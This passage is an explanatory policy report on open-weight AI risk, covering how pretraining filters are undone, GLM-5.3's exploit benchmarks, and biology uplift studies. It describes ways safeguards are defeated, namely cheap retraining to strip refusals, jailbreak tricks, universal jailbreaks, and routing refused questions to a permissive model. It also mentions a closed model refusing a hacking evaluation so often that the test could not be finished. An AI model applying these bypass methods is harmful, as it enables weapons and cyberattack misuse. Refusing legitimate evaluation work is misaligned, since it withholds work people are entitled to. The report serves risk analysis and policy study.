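In a follow-up study, researchers at AISI, SecureBio and several universities estimate that an attacker who already had suitable data could reverse the Deep Ignorance filter for less than $100 (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*). Their own experiments used protein language models, which learn from protein sequences and which developers typically release with open weights. They removed viral proteins from the training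 data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others, and the effect grew with model size. However, most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and for some others filtering made almost no difference to predictions about mutations. Training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 at most.

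Extra training may make filtering harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Undoing this took three times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone in their smallest model, and 20 times as much in their largest, which had about a billion parameters. If the trend continues, the protection could be substantial in larger models, but nobody has tested it on them.

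Another approach is to train the model so that dangerous knowledge collects in parts the developer can later remove. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a network with four small added modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. When the network trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the shared part of the network learns only some of the time. Deleting the module later removes most of the virology knowledge. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run yields 16 possible versions of the model.

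In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the training data. It worked better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels, because unlabelled virology text still tended to collect in the virology module. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) described an earlier version of the idea, which also handled labelling errors better than filtering did.

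For open-weight releases, the method's main attraction is commercial. A developer could delete the risky modules before publishing and keep the full model for vetted customers, without paying to train two models. However, the published version would be no harder to retrain than a model trained on filtered data. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary, and the company has not used the method in any Claude model.

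| Protection | Model | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals or unlearning added later (Casper and colleagues) | Various | Dozens to several hundred steps | Undone |
| Filtering out threat-related biology (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens | Substantial resistance |
| Filtering out viral proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion parameters | $47 to $79 of computing | Undone |
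| Filtering out medicine (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion parameters | 0.10 million tokens | Undone |
| Filtering out medicine and suppressing it (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion parameters | 2.09 million tokens | Undone |
| Deleting a module (Roland and colleagues) | 800 million parameters | About 0.5 million tokens | Resisted about as well as filtering |

These figures are hard to compare. Filtering looks 3,000 times more durable in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment than in Glarou and Jaggi's, but the models, subjects and measures were different. Glarou and Jaggi counted a protection as undone once the model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues instead asked factual questions, and a model may learn a field's style well before it learns many of its facts. The modular models underwent about one six-hundredth of the retraining that O'Brien and colleagues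 used, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover at least part of what they removed.

### Whether these protections change the decision

A protection that costs $100 to remove makes practically no difference against the attacker that OpenAI imagined. A developer worried about such attackers should judge a model trained on filtered data almost as if the data had not been filtered, unless the missing data is hard to get.

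O'Brien and colleagues think that obtaining the training data may be an obstacle for attackers. The public dataset they used in their attacks cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and its contents are fairly harmless. A dangerous dataset would probably take more expertise to make. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also concludes that restoring filtered knowledge would be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an adversary. Estimates that an attack would cost under $100 assume that the attacker already has the data. That is a big assumption for laboratory know-how, but a smaller one for protein sequences, which biologists routinely share.

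A filter could matter more against amateurs, some of whom couldn't retrain a model whatever their budget. But they may not have to. If one skilled person restores the missing knowledge and posts the result, everyone else can download it, as they already can with the thousands of models that people have modified not to refuse requests. It is hard to guess how often this would happen. Far fewer people want a chatbot that knows how to make a pathogen than the many who want one that doesn't refuse, but a virologist might restore that knowledge for good reasons.

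A filtered model can also look things up. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models did well on questions about biological threats. An extra safeguard added after training reduced this, but none of their defences held when a model was both retrained and given such passages. Supplied passages may be less of a risk than these results suggest, because a person who can easily find the passage has less need of the model. Experts search their own field better than novices do, and models may likewise search better in fields they know. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

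Their list of 16 open problems includes several others that bear on the decision to publish. It is unclear whether a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless documents that pass the filter, or whether larger models need stricter filters because they learn more from less data. Developers could also release a model in stages, such as by keeping part of it on their own servers at first, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part. So far, encrypting the weights so that they work only with the developer's cooperation is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, which are thousands of times smaller than GLM-5.3.

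### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering training data works best when the danger lies in specialised facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering worked for them but not for researchers who had filtered out toxic text, since a model can produce rude text or comply with a harmful request without specialised knowledge. Much of the biology relevant to weapons is specialised in this way, but the filter still has to be thorough. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cut.

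Hacking depends much more on ordinary programming, and a developer can't remove the skill of finding bugs without ruining the model for programmers. Bad planning and poor use of tools held gpt-oss back on the simulated networks more than gaps in its knowledge of hacking did, and developers are trying to correct those faults for all their customers.

Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable modules. But they judged success by how well the model predicted the text of cybersecurity papers, and the model's shared part had trained on a large amount of ordinary code. A model might predict such papers badly and still be good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Hacking looks like one of them, so a developer who wants to publish a strong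 programming model can't count on filtering to make it bad at hacking.

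## Cyberattacks: the case that the line has been crossed

The claim that open models are already too dangerous rests mainly on hacking, and since August 2026 mainly on GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues made the argument for Anthropic in September. Spelled out in full, it has four premises:

1. A model that anyone can download can build working attacks.
2. Its safeguards don't stop people who want to misuse it.
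3. People who lacked the skill or money for such attacks, or who feared being watched, can now carry them out.
4. The harm this adds is large.

An absolute threshold at the ability to build working attacks requires at most the first two. A marginal-risk threshold requires all four, and a net-benefit threshold also requires showing that the harm exceeds what defenders and other users gain. The evidence is strong at the top of the list and weakens further down.

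### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

A flaw in a program is of little use to an attacker without an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do what the attacker wants. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, the model's skill at writing exploits concerned Anthropic most. Mythos Preview could turn flaws into partial exploits and combine them into a complete attack.

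GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Z.ai trained it specifically to find them by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own scores comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model that only vetted organisations can use. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws in code and confirming that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

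Much of the dispute is about ExploitBench, a benchmark that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Software then runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points. A model earns a few points for making V8 crash, more for reading and changing memory that should be out of reach, and all 16 for running arbitrary code. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* describes these steps as five tiers.

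Anthropic counted only complete exploits. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built one in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). A difference that small could easily be chance.

The second benchmark had 100 tasks from open-source projects in OSS-Fuzz, a Google programme that tests such projects for bugs. To pass, a model had to take full control of which instructions the program ran next. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic takes this as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold, though a rise from zero to 4% on 100 tasks is weak evidence for that by itself.

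An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, and spent less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic's researchers then gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, a Chrome bug that was already public, and it built a working attack in eight hours of computing. This took 20 minutes of a person's time, and the run would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

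Anthropic competes with Z.ai. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap alternative to them, and the study ends with a call for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own machines, thinks Anthropic's concern can be both genuine and convenient. Evaluators with no model to sell have also tested GLM-5.3, so the evidence doesn't come only from Anthropic.

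### What government evaluators found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has assessed three Chinese open models since June. It judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months before GLM-5.2. In CAISI's ExploitBench assessment, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, compared with 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, then tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) ranks it ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models. Kimi K3 did not manage to run arbitrary code on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. It did better on AISI's simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with step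 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it access to the network.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". Vonk reports that CAISI placed it about four months behind the best American models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best American score was 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, where the best was 44.4%.

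Japan's AI Safety Institute was the last to address the question, and it changed its answer within a month. On 2 October it reported that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open models only to a limited extent. That report covered GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 was already available. On 30 October it published results for GLM-5.3, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) describes in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*. GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 of 16 points on ExploitBench, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. GLM-5.3 reached the top tier on eight of the 41 flaws, Opus 4.8 on one and GLM-5.2 on none.

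The table converts each evaluator's results to a share of the available ExploitBench points.

| Evaluator | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | 21.4% | | | Mythos Preview 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24% | 32% | | |
| Z.ai, August | | | 54.4% | Mythos 5 78.0% |
| CAISI, September (from Vonk) | | | 61.1% | Best American model 100% |
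| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October (from 日本時事新聞) | 21.0% | | 52.1% | Opus 4.8 32.6% |

Different scoring rules explain some of the spread in GLM-5.3's results. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese institute generally allowed one. Z.ai combined what the model achieved across three revisions, according to its model page *GLM-5.3*.

Most importantly for the threshold, the evaluators agree that GLM-5.3 can finish several exploits for V8, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 could get only part of the way to one. CAISI's results and Z.ai's own scores put the best closed models ahead of GLM-5.3. The Japanese institute compared it with only one closed model, Opus 4.8, which did worse. Anthropic's finding is fairly close to CAISI's four-month estimate, although its comparison with Mythos Preview sounds more alarming, since Mythos Preview was already five months old when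 Anthropic published the comparison.

Anthropic may still have made GLM-5.3 look closer to Mythos Preview than it is. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview, with occasional human hints, averaged 9.90 points on ExploitBench and reached the top tier on 21 flaws. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3's average was not far below that, but it reached the top tier on only eight. The settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that GLM-5.3 gets stuck near the end more often than Anthropic's near-tie implies.

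### From the laboratory to real targets

The most serious objection to these results is that the tests are easier than real attacks. The Japanese institute points out that its exploits ran against V8 alone, while a real browser has further protections, including a sandbox that confines each part of the program. Taking control of V8 doesn't by itself give an attacker control of the computer. The 41 flaws were already public, and the model may have read about them in training, so the results don't show that it can find new ones. AISI's simulated network is also easier to attack than a real one, because it has no active defenders or penalty for setting off an alarm, and its designers deliberately included a route for the attacker.

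Anthropic's browser session partly addresses this, because the bugs were unknown and the session produced a web page that read a visitor's files. But it was only one session, run by experts at a rival company. Known flaws are also dangerous until people install the fix, and an attacker who starts from a published patch is in much the same position as a model tested on ExploitBench. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, again in simulation.

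Tests can also underestimate a model. When the Japanese institute first ran GLM-5.3, it averaged 0.61 points, far below its predecessor. On 32 of the 41 tasks, the model had never submitted anything for grading. After the testers changed three settings, two of which controlled whether the model could see its earlier reasoning, the average rose almost fourteenfold. An attacker can make the same changes and has a strong incentive to keep trying. The institute therefore warns against concluding that an open model lacks an ability because one test didn't detect it.

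The results support the claim that a published model can build working attacks, at least against some flaws and when a competent person directs it. They don't show that it could reliably break into a well-defended organisation.

### Whether the safeguards hold

GLM-5.3 refuses when someone asks it outright to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tested three ways around this, running each 50 times in a simulated setting. The three methods worked 64%, 92% and 100% of the time. None worked against Claude models with their safeguards on, and two of them can't be used on Claude at all because they need a kind of access that Anthropic doesn't give its customers.

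Vonk reports that permanently removing the model's refusals took Anthropic about 2,200 hours on a specialised chip, worth roughly $4,400. Afterwards the model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Other people put modified copies online within days of the release, so most people who want to misuse the model wouldn't have to spend even that.

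Some misuse doesn't trigger refusals. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious requests, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks to get past its refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for an exploit without stating a purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting such work either. CAISI tested the models only as released and regards its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

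One could object that a useful security model should behave this way. Defenders also build exploits, to prove a flaw is real and needs repair, and their requests look the same as those of criminals. A company with a closed model can check who the customer is, as Anthropic does for Mythos 5. The developer of an open model has to help both groups or neither.

A stronger objection is that skilled attackers often get past the safeguards of closed models too, as the 2025 International AI Safety Report found. Claude's perfect record covers only the approaches that Anthropic chose to test on its own product, so the real gap between open and closed models is smaller than 100% against zero. But a smaller gap doesn't make GLM-5.3's safeguards any better, and people on both sides largely accept that those safeguards can't hold. Even Joshua Saxe, a security writer and prominent opponent of restrictions,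 writes in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that training GLM-5.2 to agree to anything "should be trivial".

### Who can attack now

Cost is the easiest barrier to measure, and it has clearly fallen. The Japanese institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 ExploitBench flaws would cost $679.28 at advertised prices. The model reached the top tier on eight of them, at about $85 per success. Those prices are for using the model through a provider. Someone who wants privacy has to run it on rented or purchased data-centre hardware, since it is far too large for a laptop. According to Vonk, people used to need admission to an access programme for vetted defenders, and now they need only pay to rent the hardware.

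The evidence that these models help unskilled attackers is weaker. Security researchers worry that such models reduce the skill an attacker needs, as Axios reported of GLM-5.2, but none of the evaluations measured this, and specialists ran the tests. An Anthropic researcher got a browser exploit with less than an hour of attention, which shows that the model saves experts a lot of time. A beginner might not know what to ask for, notice that the model had made a mistake, or know what to do with the result. An uplift study could settle this by comparing amateurs who have GLM-5.3 with amateurs who have only the internet and a closed model with its safeguards on.

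Saxe thinks the risk of being exposed by company monitoring discouraged many attackers from relying on AI before GLM-5.2. A criminal who wanted to use the best models, he writes, had to set up fake accounts, keep them open and coax the model into helping. Even if this worked, the company running the model kept a record. If it later noticed the account, it could reveal the attacker's methods, aims and targets to defenders. Saxe compares this to hiding in a panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard can watch any inmate at any time.

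Saxe thinks GLM-5.2 removed that risk because it was the first open model widely considered capable of long tasks with little supervision, and it runs on eight data-centre chips "in a warehouse somewhere". He expects criminals to start selling each other access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. The effects would be broad, because little in the criminal economy depends on any single task. A gang could have agents break into networks and spread through them with only occasional supervision, and fraudsters could keep up long, convincing relationships with many victims at once.

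The argument is plausible and identifies something capability tests miss. Two models with the same ExploitBench score aren't equally useful to a criminal if a provider records the use of only one of them. But Saxe infers the deterrent effect from how little attackers seemed to be using AI, which could have other explanations, such as habit or the success of older methods. Saxe himself cites Anthropic's reports of people using Claude for extortion and espionage, so some attackers were not deterred. However, the public knows about those campaigns because Anthropic could see them.

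A commenter on Saxe's post raised the further difficulty that malicious actors had used DeepSeek's powerful, open V4 models surprisingly little compared with Claude Code, Anthropic's closed programming tool. One possible reason is that large models are hard to run privately, while renting them from a provider lets the provider monitor their use. If so, organised criminal groups that can manage their own hardware will gain most at first, and lone amateurs will have to wait for Saxe's black market.

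However, skilled groups may gain less than expected. In a second essay, *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that a skilled and well-funded team can already break into any organisation it likes. For such a team, GLM-5.3 would mainly save time. Abilities would change most among people with intermediate skills, who can run a server and follow technical instructions but couldn't write a browser exploit. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of them want to commit crimes.

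### How much harm this adds

The added harm from successful attacks can be written roughly as

added harm = N₁s₁d₁ − N₀s₀d₀

where N is the number of serious attempts in a year, s is the share that succeed and d is the average damage. The subscript 1 stands for the world with the published model and 0 for the world without it. Benchmarks say something about how high s₁ could go. They say almost nothing about the other five quantities.

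The answer depends heavily on the missing numbers. Suppose criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year with or without the model, each success does $1 million of damage, and 10% succeed without the model. Raising the success rate to 12% would add $20 million of damage a year, while raising it to 30% would add $200 million. A score of 8.34 on ExploitBench is compatible with either rate. The number of attempts could also rise if attacks become cheap enough.

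People who think the added harm is large mostly argue from the models' abilities. Fasano and colleagues write that Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because it expected this skill to spread and make damaging attacks much easier. They judge what attackers could do with GLM-5.3 but do not forecast the damage.

The main reply is that the damage hasn't appeared. On 6 October, more than a month after the release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert observed that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, which he thinks weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Saxe argued similarly in July that attackers have had AI that writes convincing messages for years without it transforming their business. He reads reports from AI companies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as showing that AI mostly improves existing methods.

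A month without reported attacks is weak evidence, though. Criminals need time to adopt a tool, victims often discover a break-in late, and when an attacker runs the model privately, no company has a record linking it to the attack. The lack of reports does count against the most alarming prediction, an immediate wave of attacks that anyone could trace to the model. It is much weaker evidence against a slower increase, and the attacks that investigators have recorded since then need to be considered separately.

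The harm also depends on what defenders did in the meantime. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before comparable models were public. On updated machines, GLM-5.3 can't exploit the vulnerabilities they repaired. Defenders can now use GLM-5.3 as well.

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low partly because attackers already had free tools for finding flaws. GLM-5.3 weakens that reason because it can also write the exploits. The benchmarks test only the attacking side, so they don't show whether GLM-5.3 has also shifted the balance between attackers and defenders.

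### Why Saxe still opposes restrictions

Saxe believes open models have given attackers a serious new ability, and he calls GLM-5.2 an emergency. But he thinks restricting models, open or closed, makes everyone less safe.

Saxe's first reason is that defenders have more to gain. They outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can look for flaws before releasing it. They are also currently losing, which gives them a motive to adopt AI quickly. Saxe therefore wants companies to offer their strongest closed models widely, with monitoring, instead of reserving them for a few partners. If attackers are going to use open models in private anyway, keeping Mythos from ordinary defenders mostly hurts the defenders.

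He also thinks restriction can't work. Open models are only months behind closed ones, and stopping their spread would take more cooperation than the United States and China have managed on Taiwan, Iran or the climate. A column in Lawfare likewise calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It advises governments to prepare, mainly by improving the security of their own and private systems, for a world in which anyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

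Saxe wants American companies to publish stronger open models, though he concedes that this would give attackers more ability "in the shadows". He argues that if American companies leave the market, much of the democratic world could end up letting Chinese models run commands on its servers, and he considers this a far greater danger than helping criminals.

That last comparison is the least supported part of his case. A developer can't send commands to a downloaded model, so the danger would have to come from something hidden in the weights or from dependence on future versions. Both are possible, but Saxe doesn't estimate either. His confidence in defenders is also questionable. The weaknesses he most wants them to fix include administration pages open to the internet, outdated software and accounts without a second login step. Many defenders left these weaknesses in place even though they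 could have fixed them all without AI.

His argument against restriction is stronger, at least for a model that has already been released. Nobody can withdraw GLM-5.3, so a ban on using it would bind law-abiding companies while criminals kept their copies. The argument is weaker for an unreleased model, because even a delay of several months could give defenders time to find and repair flaws. How much they would gain depends on how quickly they make the repairs and how soon another developer releases a similar model.

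Anthropic and Saxe thus agree about much of what open models can do for attackers but recommend different responses. Anthropic asks governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Saxe would focus instead on getting AI to defenders, even if that means accepting stronger open models.

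## Biological weapons: the case that the line is crossed or close

The case that open models have reached a dangerous level in biology is indirect. Researchers can test whether a model can attack a browser by giving it a copy of one, but they can't responsibly run the equivalent test with a biological weapon. The case therefore relies on what companies have admitted about their closed models and on harmless tests that stand in for the dangerous work.

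### The two thresholds

AI companies mostly use two thresholds for biology. The lower one concerns people with little training. Anthropic's version applies to a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. OpenAI's "High" level, which the company used to assess gpt-oss, is similar. A model reaches the higher threshold when it could help trained scientists create a new threat worse than the known ones.

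A beginner needs a model to explain patiently what any specialist knows, while a specialist needs ideas and analysis at the level of a good colleague. A model past the lower threshold increases the number of people who could attempt an attack, and one past the higher threshold could also increase the damage from the worst attack.

Neither threshold has an agreed number. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for a novice. Doubling a novice's chance of success matters far more if the chance rises from 1% to 2% than if it rises from one in a million to two in a million.

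### Why people fear biology more than hacking

An infection can spread far beyond the people an attacker infects directly. If each infected person infects two others, 100 cases lead to more than 100,000 new ones in the tenth round of infection. Some malware also spreads by itself, but a software company can often write a fix within days and send it to millions of machines overnight, while there is no comparable way to immunize people.

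In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei describes an asymmetry between attackers and defenders. He worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. He presents this as a worry that testing should confirm or dispel.

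If Amodei is right, the main argument for publishing models that are good at hacking doesn't apply to biology. Saxe thinks such models help defenders more than attackers because defenders can find and repair flaws in their own software first. A model might help scientists design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and vaccinate people with it.

The asymmetry isn't fixed, though, because some defences, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA, stocks of good masks and cleaner indoor air, work against many pathogens and can be in place before an attack. The asymmetry also affects how bad an attack could be, but is little evidence of how likely one is. Competent people who want to start a pandemic appear to be very rare. Still, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) reports that AI developers and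 the American and British government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern.

### From Claude Opus 4 to open models

The argument that open models are at or near the lower threshold goes like this:

1. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4 had reached the lower threshold.
2. Opus 4 was not a freak. Several models of about that time outscored expert virologists on a demanding test of laboratory knowledge.
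3. Open models catch up with closed ones in less than a year.
4. So open models are now at or near the threshold.

Anthropic's doubt rested partly on small trials in which people without specialist training planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with a model and some with only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that the trials showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Participants with Opus 4 scored roughly two and a half times as high as those without it. But Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies often had only 8 to 10 participants. The participants in these trials also only wrote plans.

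"Could not rule out" is also a much weaker claim than "found". Anthropic could act on its doubt fairly easily by adding filters, although these would refuse some legitimate biologists. The developer of an open model doesn't have that option. If an open model is as capable as Opus 4, the same doubt applies to it, but that doubt is still not a finding that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic's doubt about Opus 4 concerned only beginners. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Opus 4 and the later Sonnet 4.5 as well below the higher threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research.

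### What the virology test measures

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical virology lab work, with an emphasis on troubleshooting experiments. Some include images. SecureBio built the test around methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses, and left out openly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others.

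The virologists who took the test had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. They averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% in 2025, better than 94% of them. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done.

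Other tests give similar results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and, by up to 90%, at troubleshooting.

These scores are good evidence that models have practical knowledge that used to be scarce, but weaker evidence that a beginner could use it. Virologists wrote the questions in technical language and included all the relevant details, but a beginner may not know which details matter. GPT-5.5 also got almost half the questions wrong. An expert would often notice a wrong answer, while a beginner might spend a month acting on it.

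OpenAI didn't treat success on such tests as proof of danger. It placed o3 below its High level a few weeks before Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached a similar threshold. The VCT would have been most useful if models had done badly on it, because low scores could have reassured people. The best models now beat all the experts, and a high score mostly removes a reason to think a model is safe.

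### How far behind open models are in biology

AISI estimates from other organisations' data that open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report* puts them less than a year behind. Both estimates are of general ability. AISI's own estimate of four to seven months came from hacking tests. The gap could vary by subject, particularly if an open model's developer filtered the training data.

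Even so, more than eighteen months have passed since Anthropic released Opus 4, over twice AISI's longest estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. Unless open models are unusually weak in biology, they should have caught up with Opus 4 by now.

OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on the biology tests that SecureBio helped run, and the weights of gpt-oss itself have been public since August 2025. If o3's level of knowledge is enough to cross the lower threshold, then three months after Anthropic's announcement, someone able to repeat OpenAI's training could have brought an open model roughly to that threshold.

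SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on hacking and biology tasks in 2026. It found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in both areas, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Both closed models came out long after Opus 4, so GLM-5.2 is well past the point where Anthropic's doubts began, provided SaferAI's tasks measure the same kind of ability.

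CAISI didn't publish a biology score for GLM-5.2, but it judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out seven months after Opus 4. On olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, a difference within the margin of error. This supports SaferAI's estimate, though answering olympiad questions is a very different skill from fixing a failing experiment.

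At least one developer of open models now runs specialised tests itself. The American company Reflection AI tested its new model, Beam, on a text-only version of the VCT and two other SecureBio tests, one about dangerous human pathogens and one about knowledge that only a few experts in the world have. Z.ai, by contrast, published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web.

### Whether open models refuse

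SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its biology tasks. It contrasted this with Claude Opus 4.7, which refused so often in the hacking test that SaferAI couldn't finish it, but The Next Web's account gives no refusal rate for Claude in biology.

CAISI got a less extreme result with a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models, so it must have refused some. The two organisations probably tested different things. SaferAI's tasks had legitimate uses as well as harmful ones, while CAISI chose its questions for their sensitivity. CAISI's hacking tests had shown a similar split between openly malicious requests and ambiguous ones. In biology, CAISI measured only how fully the model answered, not whether it was correct. Publicly known tricks for getting past refusals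 often made the answers less detailed.

Beam appears to be more careful. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the model refuses or redirects harmful requests 88.9% of the time, averaged over several kinds of harm. That figure matters mainly for people who can't or won't remove the model's refusals.

Many closed models didn't refuse reliably in 2025 either. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from the models, almost all of which were closed. An open model of equal ability would have given these people little they couldn't already get. In 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on almost any subject) in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

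But some closed models have become much stricter. Anthropic restricts Claude Fable 5's answers to a wide range of biological research questions. As closed models become stricter, an equally capable open model adds more to what a misuser can do.

Some people switch models when one refuses. Anthropic describes a platform that gave virologists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform's developer programmed it to send questions that Claude would refuse to a more permissive competitor. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of these scientists meant harm, but this workaround suggests that one company's refusals achieve little if an equally good alternative is easy to reach.

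### Early experiments with people

The argument depends most on whether models help beginners, which uplift studies test directly. The first to involve an open model was a 2023 exercise by Anjali Gopal and colleagues, most of them at MIT. They gave 17 people one to three hours with two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and asked them to find out how someone could obtain and release a historical pandemic virus. The ordinary version usually refused, but a version that the researchers had cheaply retrained to comply gave some participants nearly all the information they were looking for.

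Gopal and colleagues showed early on that a released model's refusals offer little protection. But they did not measure uplift, because their study had no comparison group using only the internet. This is one reason Kapoor and colleagues later judged the study incomplete.

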